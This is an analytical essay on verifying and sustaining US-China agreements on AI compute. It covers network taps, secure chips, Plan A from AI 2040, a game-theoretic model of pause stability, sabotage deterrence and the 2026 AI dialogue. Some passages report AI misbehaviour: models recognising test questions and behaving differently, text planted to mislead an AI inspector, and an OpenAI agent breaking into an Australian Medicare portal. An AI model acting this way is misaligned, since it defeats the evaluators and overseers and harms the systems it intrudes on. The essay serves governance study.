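A *network tap* goes further by recording the contents of the traffic. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Naci Cankaya, 2026) describes a design in which the tap sends inspectors only a short fingerprint of each record, while the inspected country keeps the record itself. Inspectors later pick fingerprints at random, and the country must produce the matching records so that separate computers can repeat the work. If the country alters a record, the record no longer matches its fingerprint.

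Random checks can be sparse and still catch a large violation. If inspectors examine a fraction $p$ of all records and a forbidden job leaves $n$ of them, the chance that they examine at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Checking one record in a thousand gives inspectors a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one record from a job that leaves 1,000, and a more than 99 percent chance for a job that leaves 5,000. They must also recognise the violation from the records they see. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on how much the cheat stands to gain.

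Repeating the work exactly is hard because different machines may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. A cheat could hide information in these differences. Cankaya argues that inspectors can reproduce the original result if the country records details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip handled at once.

Inspectors also have to check that the declared work accounts for all the chips' time. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A country whose chips performed $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations might declare a job of $10^{25}$ and say that the remaining third was repetition, but some of that third could have been a secret job.

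False alarms are another problem. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If a country can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, the checks won't deter cheating, but if its rival treats every bug as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree beforehand on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that must end by identifying either an error or a deliberate breach.

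### Secure chips and devices beside them

Inspectors could learn the most if the chips kept trustworthy logs of their own work. Several companies already sell or plan chips with *Confidential Computing* features. These create a trusted execution environment, which could also let an inventor safely show an idea to a buyer. With such chips, a country could prove that a model passed a safety test and that it later deployed the same model. Testing the public version would prove less, because the developer might recognise the test questions and treat them differently, and outsiders would learn nothing about models that it only uses internally.

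Even a secure test depends on evaluators knowing what to test for and how to bring out everything a model can do. Hardware can't solve either problem, and Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluators still struggle with both.

The security of today's chips is also doubtful. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Engineers often can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture, so countries might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Four million is roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, but only a fifth of the current world stock of leading AI chips.

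A cheaper option is to put a small secure processor next to each existing AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens the case. Researchers call such devices *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*. The processor can be simple and slow, which makes it easier to secure than the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version that only reports a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Inspectors would need access to every chip to install the devices, so they would still have to find any hidden chips.

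Rivals would also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Countries could respond by designing the device together and making each engineer justify every choice. Or each bloc could build its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be tolerable, even if it raised the overhead from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. Inspectors would still have to watch the factories and take apart randomly chosen devices, because a factory could depart from a sound design.

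### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

People can reveal things that monitoring devices miss, such as a data centre that has no devices installed. Countries could protect and reward staff who report violations, let inspectors interview engineers, and continue to spy on one another. Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping track of the few hundred to few thousand specialists who could contribute to a secret project. If many of them disappeared from their usual jobs, that would be a warning sign.

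These methods need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues think they could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. But nobody knows how well they would work. A small and loyal team might keep a secret for years, and some people lie well in interviews. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the other side's permission, but other governments can't easily check what the agencies report. The methods are most promising against large projects, because any one of the many employees could expose the violation.

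### Hardware that blocks a violation

Some of the same devices could stop forbidden work as well as report it. A chip might slow down unless it regularly received a new licence, which inspectors would grant after checking a log of its activity. If someone moved the chip to a hidden data centre, it would soon become useless.

Under an agreement that only verifies compliance, a hidden project can continue until someone finds it and other countries decide what to do, so the agreement depends on detecting the project while there is still time to respond. Hardware locks that block prohibited work make a quick response less important. But they don't restrict older chips that lack them, and Baker and colleagues say that making chips tamper-proof still faces major technical challenges.

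Locks also create a danger, because whoever controls the licences could shut down a rival's data centres in a crisis. The parties could require several governments to approve any shutdown, or they could let each country license its own chips through a few machines that inspectors monitor. The inspectors would see every licence request, including those from undeclared chips, but would have no power to block any. A country that feared sabotage would probably find this easier to accept.

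Early agreements will probably have to rely on verification, with traffic caps as a crude way to block large training runs on existing chips. Licensing makes more sense later, if countries trust the hardware by then and most old chips are out of use.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

When a state reveals enough to show that it is complying with an agreement, it can also reveal information that its rival could exploit. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to show compliance would also reveal too much. They found evidence of the problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. The country in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, which kept inspectors away from its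 vulnerable site, faced the same problem.

Inspections that reveal secrets may be riskier for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a spy who copies a model's weights has the model, while an inspector who learns how a warhead works still has to build one. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. It also sees little interest from the United States, because the US can regulate its own companies without an international agreement.

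As with proofs of hidden strength, the best reply is to give inspectors only the answer to a narrow question. Nuclear scientists have built systems that do this, such as CIVET, which analyses radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. Lawfare notes that human inspectors remember whatever they see, whereas both sides can examine a program in advance and confirm that it keeps only what it needs.

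Cankaya's design applies the same idea to AI. Sampled records go into a sealed room inside the inspected country's data centre, which holds three small groups of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. All three groups repeat the work, and an answer leaves the room only if their results match. The records never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

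This would meet the Chinese objection that Chatham House describes, provided that Beijing trusted the room. That trust would be hard to establish, because some of the computers inside would belong to a rival and would handle the weights that China wants to protect. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter, and lists several unsolved problems, such as how to supply the room with power securely. The paper is a draft, and Cankaya invites specialists to find its mistakes.

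Sealed rooms also don't help inspectors find a hidden data centre, because someone has to enter or observe places that the country says are irrelevant, and some of those may be military sites. Nor do they help when the information inspectors are allowed to learn is itself sensitive. Rivals can judge a country's strength from a count of its chips, and could use a list of its data centres as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union nonetheless told each other where their nuclear bases were.

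Other questions have no simple yes or no answer, such as whether a set of conversations amounts to a banned influence campaign. An AI inspector could read the conversations inside the room and report only its verdict. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which a system built on Anthropic's Claude used power, temperature and similar readings to judge whether chips were training a model or running one. Judging what the work is for would be much harder, and a cheater could plant text in the records to mislead the inspector.

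### From prototypes to a treaty

Parts of these systems now exist. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have used confidential computing to run a safety test without exposing confidential material. The firms Ulyssean and Amodo built prototype network taps in 2025 and 2026. Amodo has also begun testing ways to fill a machine's memory with random data and confirm that no room remains for a hidden model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would stop data from leaking through hidden channels. Its designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave the search for undeclared chips to others.

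None of these tests shows that the equipment would withstand a determined government. The UK pilot involved willing partners, and the traffic-cap experiment used four chips. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* nevertheless concludes that, with serious effort, countries could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years.

US-China talks had not reached that stage by November 2026. Before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, VOA reported in *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) that American and Chinese officials planned to discuss how to warn each other about AI safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. They had discussed an emergency channel for serious incidents in September, but it was not yet operating. Such a channel could help keep a misunderstanding from becoming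 a crisis, but it would not let either country check how the other was using its chips.

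## Keeping an agreement stable while capabilities grow

Inspectors can show that a country has broken an agreement, but the agreement will not last long if countries often want to break it. Two countries may sign a pause because both gain from it, but two years later, after AI has improved, one of them may gain more by cheating. The terms therefore have to suit both sides at every stage, and both sides also need a plan in case the agreement collapses anyway.

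*AI 2040* (2026), by the American nonprofit AI Futures Project, contains an unusually detailed proposal called Plan A. Like the group's earlier *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of a US-China race, Plan A is a year-by-year story, but the group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China delay *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, from about 2030 to 2040. Lead author Thomas Larsen said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread a change that might otherwise take a single year over perhaps a decade.

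### The terms of Plan A

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a timetable in which the United States proposes a joint slowdown in 2029 and China accepts. All new training stops while companies declare their chips and each country fits the other's data centres with monitoring devices. Companies can keep running their existing models. Development resumes in 2030 under shared rules, and AI gradually improves until it matches top human experts in 2035. Its capabilities then stay at that level for five years while researchers and AI systems work on making AI trustworthy. In 2040 regulators begin to relax the limits.

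The declarations start with companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Within a year they cover every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100s. Investigators cannot trace about 1 percent of sales. Satellite images reveal half of that, and both governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who declares the rest. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by project contributor Scott Alexander, puts the traced share of existing chips slightly lower, at 98.5 percent. Either figure would be far more than Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can trace from public information.

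Alexander argues that China would have reason to agree, because its leaders share many of American leaders' worries about AI and because a country that is losing a race should welcome an enforced tie. But the tie is unequal, since the parties give 35 percent of computing power and robots to the United States, 20 percent to China and 45 percent to everyone else. China might not accept 20 percent, and bargaining disputes of this kind can prevent an agreement even when every party would gain from it.

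Plan A also makes nearly all AI research public. Rival companies and outside auditors can then see how developers train each model, and a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors can copy. But secret projects can copy published discoveries too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by a member of the team, estimates that 38 percent of overall progress would leak to secret projects in a usable form, compared with 7 percent under strict secrecy. Partly for this reason, Plan A aims for AI to improve mainly through bigger training runs, which depend on data centres that a government can switch off, and not through better algorithms, which can't be recalled once they spread.

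### Preparing for a collapse

Building so many data centres also creates a danger. By 2034 in the story, the world has computing power equal to 60 billion H100s. If the deal collapsed, the two countries would resume their race with far more computing power than they had when they signed. *Plan A by AI 2040* says that the new race could be much faster and more dangerous than the one the deal prevented, especially if a shortage of chips would otherwise have kept AI from rapidly improving itself.

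Under a proposal called *mutually assured compute destruction*, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its new ones in Canada. Neither country can defend its centres there, so if the deal collapses, each destroys its own chips before the other can seize them. Each also keeps a smaller stock of chips in storage, in proportions that reflect the balance of power before the deal, so a collapse would return both countries to roughly where they started. If the data centres were at home, each country might instead keep its chips and race, or fight to defend them.

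In the story, AI systems and robots do about 85 percent of all work, by value, in 2035, so losing most of the world's computing power would be an economic disaster. That gives both governments a strong reason to keep the deal. But it also gives each of them a reason to hesitate when the time comes to destroy its own data centres, and a rival may count on that hesitation. Starting the arrangement would be hard as well, since Patell and Guest doubt that the United States would place its chips abroad.

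### The authors' own odds

*Five counterintuitive insights* reports an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. A constant risk would be about 7 percent a year, or 29 percent over the five-year pause. Alexander points to the record of arms control. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine strained them and the last one expired in 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

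The essay puts the risk at about 20 percent that a secret project overtakes the deal or threatens to. The team's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, this modelling is still very uncertain and the team disagreed about it.

A much more efficient algorithm would make even a small hidden stock of chips dangerous. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that Plan A does too little to stop researchers from finding and publishing such an algorithm, and proposed restricting what they may share. Another asked how that would help if the American and Chinese governments both knew the algorithm, since each could run it in secret. The plan does try to slow research on algorithms, but counting chips will no longer protect anyone if dangerous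 AI eventually needs only a few of them.

The authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan. Hamamoto collected their estimates for the main paths the United States could take. The two middle columns of the table give median estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the authors, and the last column gives the range across five authors.

| Path | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
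|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown (Plan A) | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage of China's programme | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Domestic regulation only | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than the other paths in the table. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives better odds for a slowdown that goes well. It puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent if countries carry out Plan A competently for ten years, and at 50 percent for a crude slowdown that only caps computing power. The gap suggests that much of the plan's value depends on skilful regulation, which an agreement can require but not guarantee.

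### A halt instead of a slowdown

A stricter agreement would stop AI capabilities from advancing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft of one, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research until development could proceed safely. People could keep using today's AI systems.

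The draft allows up to 16 H100s at any unmonitored site, which would cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices. Running at half their peak speed, these chips would need about 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025. Algorithms could therefore become far more efficient before a hidden site is dangerous, but inspectors would struggle to find sites that small.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would lose some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. According to Hamamoto, Plan A says a halt might be better than its own proposal, because a halt has simpler rules that regulators would be less likely to botch. Plan A still favors its own proposal, arguing that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade, and that researchers would by then have learned less about how to make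 powerful AI safe than they would under Plan A. This argument would be much weaker if a halt could last much longer than that.

### How much monitoring would deter cheating

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how long an agreement can last if both governments act only in their own interest. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause development for 36 months, but either can secretly resume. The payoffs are the same for both countries.

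| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

To get these numbers, Gan supposes that a country values survival at 1 and full control of advanced AI at another 4. If both countries pause or both race, each expects half the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

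Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up with 1.0. Gan adds inspectors who discover a secret advance at an average rate of $m$ times per month. If they discover it within the response window of $w$ months, the other country resumes development and the cheat gets only 1.0. The chance that they find nothing in time is $e^{-mw}$, so cheating doesn't pay if

$$1.0 + (3.2-1.0)\,e^{-mw} \leq 2.5.$$

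Solving for the rate of monitoring gives

$$m \geq \frac{\ln(2.2/1.5)}{w} \approx \frac{0.383}{w}.$$

With a 12-month window, $m$ must be at least 0.032 discoveries per month, which gives a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to deter cheating because an undetected breakout earns only 0.7 more than compliance, while a detected one earns 1.5 less.

A government that shares Gan's payoffs would be deterred, but anyone who depends on the agreement for safety might find a 32 percent chance of detection alarming. If a government miscalculated and cheated, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Limiting its chance of success to 10 percent would take 0.19 discoveries per month, which would require about six times as much monitoring.

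The two countries would not agree to that much monitoring. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by $27m$, where $m$ is the rate of discoveries per month. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above $1.5/27 \approx 0.056$. Even at that maximum, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time.

### Why the response window shrinks

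The agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each country is willing to pay. That requires a response window of at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. For a breakout by the follower, Gan measures the window as the time the follower would need to catch up with the paused leader. The window starts at 12 months, twice the follower's six-month lag. The follower can copy many of the leader's advances at first, but has less left to copy as it gets closer.

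During the pause, the gap in capability stays the same but both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later has more chips with which to close the gap. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so research capacity doubles every year.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed per month | Value of restraint after monitoring costs |
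|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race (worth 1.0) than pay for the monitoring. An observer who looked only at the gap between their AI systems would see no warning, because that gap wouldn't have changed.

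Gan finds several ways to extend the agreement. One is to also require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, provided inspectors can confirm it. In the simulation, matched research cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Reducing the 10 percent risk in the payoffs by the same proportion, to 6.8 percent, raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. More monitoring is then worthwhile for both countries, and both have less reason to cheat, so the agreement can last until month 25.5.

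Halving the cost of monitoring extends the last possible date to month 31.8. Only about four months of the pause remain by then, too little time for a cheat to catch up before the leader resumes as planned. Doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a cheat, the last possible date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

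Agreements between closely matched rivals are harder to sustain. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much at Gan's original price, but an agreement could start at half that price.

Gan's shrinking response window could be a problem for Plan A, which has a final pause of 60 months and calls for the world to keep building data centres. But Gan's follower can secretly use its whole growing programme, while a cheat under Plan A would have to rely mainly on hidden chips. If the hidden stock grew slowly, the window would shrink more slowly too. Even a small stock could still matter, because Gan's follower does no more research of its own than 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow, and gets most of its early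 progress by copying. A hidden stock of half a percent of the world's computing power is not negligible by comparison, particularly if Plan A makes nearly all research public for a cheat to copy.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and no evidence supports the values placed on survival and control. Nobody has measured the cost of monitoring. Cankaya's figure of less than 10 percent of the hardware's cost is an engineering target, not an estimate. The dates therefore show how much each assumption matters and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

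Two of Gan's assumptions about the response window are especially doubtful. The first is that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrank as computing power grew, the agreement could fail after month 12.4. The second is that a follower wins as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first if it resumes on schedule. The follower's breakout would then be decisive only if it could exploit its temporary lead, perhaps by attacking or making threats.

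The model also leaves out the security a country loses when inspections expose its weaknesses, which Coe and Vaynman thought was what made arms control so rare. Suppose this loss is the same whether or not the country later cheats. At the start of the pause, restraint is worth 1.64 after monitoring costs and racing is worth 1.0, so both countries would refuse to sign if the loss exceeded 0.64. By month 12 the limit would be only 0.30. Sealed rooms that reveal only an inspection's result could therefore be worth the expense even if they were no better at catching cheats.

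False alarms and private disagreements about what inspectors found would make cooperation harder still. But Gan considers only one round of decisions at a time, and countries that expected to renew the agreement repeatedly would have more to lose by breaking it.

Even with all the required monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to race gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so it races too. Good inspections can make restraint reasonable for a country that expects the other to comply, but each government would need some other reason to believe that its rival intends to keep the agreement, such as a gradual start or a record of keeping earlier promises.

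### Is racing rational?

Governments that favour racing often argue that slowing down would hand the lead to a less scrupulous rival. Gan's payoffs support this argument when there is no agreement. But the payoffs depend on how dangerous the governments believe AI to be, and a modest change in that belief can make slowing down the better choice.

Let $p_1$ be the chance of catastrophe if one country advances alone. A breakout is worth $5(1-p_1) - 0.8$, which is more than the 2.5 from mutual restraint only if $p_1$ is below 34 percent. If both governments thought the risk was higher than that, neither would want to cheat while the other complied, and they could keep the agreement without inspections. They might still race if each expected the other to race.

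Let $p_2$ be the chance of catastrophe if both countries race, and set $p_1$ back to 20 percent. If its rival races, a country gets $3(1-p_2) - 0.8$ from racing and 0.6 from waiting. Racing is therefore better only if $p_2$ is below about 53 percent, and above that a country would rather wait and let its rival win.

An agreement can weaken if one country would rather wait than race, because its rival can then break out without fearing that the country will resume development. Gan's simulation of an 18-month advance to superhuman research ability puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent if both countries race. At that risk, the threat to resume is not credible at first, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, racing is safe enough for the threat to work. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4, when the time left to respond to a breakout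 becomes too short.

The people who wrote Plan A also disagree about the danger. Hamamoto reports that their estimates of the chance of an AI takeover in a near-full-speed race range from 45 percent (Ryan Greenblatt) to 90 percent (Daniel Kokotajlo). If a lone breakout were as dangerous as such a race, a government with Gan's values would have no reason to attempt one even at the lowest of these estimates, but it would have a reason if it put the risk at 20 percent. The dispute over whether racing is rational is therefore largely about the odds of losing control of AI, which nobody yet knows how to measure.

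Racing at full speed may be a mistake for the leader even without an agreement. In Gan's simulation, a leader with a six-month lead can pause alone for 12 months before its rival overtakes it. If it spends that time on safety research, the risk of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent. This assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. If both programmes continue to completion, the risk falls only from 99 to 94 percent. A leader can use its lead to make its own AI safer, but it may still need the follower's cooperation to reduce the danger from the follower's AI.

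### Threatening to sabotage a breakout

Rivals could also deter one another without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence it calls *mutual assured AI malfunction*. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and go as far as bombing data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected such a bid to fail. The paper argues that the major powers are already in this position, and proposes making it more stable by clarifying how states would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

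Sabotage can be a stronger threat than resuming a race. Suppose it would cut the payoff for a cheat who is caught in Gan's model from 1.0 to 0. A 22 percent chance of detection would then be enough to make a breakout unprofitable, instead of 32 percent. If nothing else changed, the agreement could last until about month 30. Sabotage that only delayed a project could also help keep the peace, because rivals can compensate each other more easily for a slow shift in power than for a sudden one.

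The comparison with nuclear deterrence is partly misleading because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but sabotage has to take effect before the rival's AI gives it a decisive advantage. Sabotage therefore depends on detection and time to respond, just as an agreement does. Supporters can reply that leading AI projects need huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and that even an uncertain threat may deter. This is more convincing for the largest projects than for a hidden site with tens of thousands of chips. Even at a known data centre, a satellite image would not show whether researchers had just found a much better algorithm.

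It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. An ordinary commercial training run and a bid for dominance may look alike from the outside. Rivals could agree on a clearer trigger, such as handing all AI research over to AI systems, but they would then need inspections to tell whether anyone had done so. Without a clear trigger, a nervous government might attack a harmless project, or a government seeking dominance might advance in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack.

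A strike on a nuclear power's territory could start the war it was meant to prevent. One reply is that states can begin with deniable cyberattacks and escalate only if those fail. But the target can then improve its defences or retaliate. In the sabotage scenario that accompanies Plan A, the United States attacks China's programme to widen its lead, and the conflict escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president faces pressure either to hand control to AI systems or to escalate towards war. The scenario was written to compare policies and is not evidence that escalation is likely. It also describes one side using sabotage to get ahead, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want both sides to use the threat of sabotage to hold each other back.

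Deterrence may be more useful as support for an agreement than as a replacement for one. It requires no trust or signature, and governments will probably prepare for sabotage whatever they sign. But a country that fears sabotage will want to hide and scatter its chips, while under an agreement it would have to declare them. That would show its rival where to strike. The parties would have to accept this vulnerability, as they would under Plan A, which places each country's data centres next to its rival.

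### The political change that Plan A needs

Both countries would first have to want the deal. Alexander explains that the story assumes good American decisions but has other countries behave realistically. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that, by 2028, American leaders would have to believe that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy and China policy are inseparable. Most politicians treat them as separate subjects. If leaders believed this, they might nationalise the AI companies instead of letting private firms develop such a dangerous technology under a treaty, a possibility Plan A does not explore.

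Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), replies that anyone who thinks the plan is politically impossible should start looking for an alternative. Alexander adds that major political change tends to happen in a crisis, when governments turn to whatever plausible plan is ready. These are good reasons to prepare the plan, but they don't make its adoption more likely in the meantime. The authors put the odds of adoption at 3 to 15 percent and the odds that the plan then survives ten years at about 50 percent, so the chance that the world adopts it and keeps it intact for a decade is roughly 2 to 8 percent.

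The team has since looked for a less demanding first step. Hamamoto describes proposals from August 2026 for the United States to regulate its own companies first and seek international coordination later. One would reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A third would set a maximum level of risk.

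Gan's simulations suggest that the choice among such rules matters greatly if China keeps racing. When the leader uses 5 percent of its computing power to improve its models, 25 percent for safety and the rest for customers, the global risk of catastrophe falls from 80 percent to 41 percent. A rule that makes researchers use older models instead raises the risk from 80 percent to 87 percent, and a monthly limit on risk raises it to 97 percent. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same level. The figures depend on Gan's assumptions, including that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, but they show how a rule that makes one country's AI safer can make the world more dangerous if its rival has not agreed to slow down.

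Even willing governments would have to keep making decisions together after they signed an agreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal because it explains in detail how countries would monitor each other's computing power but not how they would make those decisions. If American regulators thought it was safe to train a stronger model and Chinese regulators disagreed, they would need a procedure, accepted by both countries in advance, for settling the disagreement.

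## Building institutions through which firms and states constrain one another

In December 2026 the United States and China had no procedure for jointly deciding whether a stronger model was safe to train. They had a dialogue on AI, a promised channel for warning each other about accidents, and a spoken understanding about military AI. The leading American companies dealt with each other under the threat of an antitrust suit, and with their government through voluntary pledges and the courts.

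### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

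Trump was frank about the limits of this cooperation. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was at least a year ahead. He also refused to share technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

A lead is a good reason not to share, since a follower can copy what is shared. It is a weaker reason not to slow down, because in Gan's model a pause is easier to sustain when the rivals are not closely matched. The US lead may also have helped the US-China AI safety talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more room to approve the talks. But Chan thought an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future (The Straits Times,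 *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

By November Trump's tone had softened. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate safety rules, but ruled out any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). That condition allows shared testing methods but probably not a slowdown, because any limit strict enough to hold back the leading companies would cost them a great deal.

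### An alarm with no agreed threshold

The incident channel is the most concrete promise the two governments have made each other, but its main terms are still undefined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements omit who staffs the channel, which incidents count, and what either side should do after an alert. The investor Stephen Wu asked AFP whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.

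In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal during an internal exercise. The Australian government learned of it only in September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Australia, an American ally, treated the breach as an accident. If the agent had entered a Chinese government system instead, Beijing might have spent those months wondering whether it was under attack.

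A government responsible for an accidental intrusion can reassure the victim more convincingly by sending an alert before the victim has noticed anything, because a deliberate attacker would lose the advantage of surprise by doing so. A message sent after the victim complains proves little, since a deliberate attacker could also call the intrusion an accident.

But a channel that works in this way also makes silence more alarming. Suppose one in five serious intrusions by foreign AI agents is deliberate. Suppose also that governments give early warning of 80 percent of the accidents and of none of the attacks. Out of 100 intrusions, 20 are then attacks and 16 are accidents that nobody reported. A victim that has received no warning should put the chance of an attack at

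$$\frac{20}{20+16} \approx 56\%,$$

compared with 20 percent if there were no channel at all. If Washington thinks an incident too small to report and Beijing thinks it large, the channel has made things worse. The two sides therefore need to agree on the threshold before they start relying on the alerts.

Chinese negotiators seem to have understood this. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, described three aims for the November dialogue in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: to agree on how to grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control; to set reporting rules that fix deadlines, the information to share, and consequences for failing to report; and to give more countries a voice. Bessent's list was softer, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on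 testing models before release and on keeping human judgement in command.

It is unclear whether the dialogue took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), said only that it was due that month. A Taiwanese news report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網, gave the date as 27 November. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have published any account of a meeting or its results.

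The American and Chinese militaries have been more active, with officials meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. A memorandum on preventing accidents remained unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Florida later in December.

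### A promise about military AI that nobody wrote down

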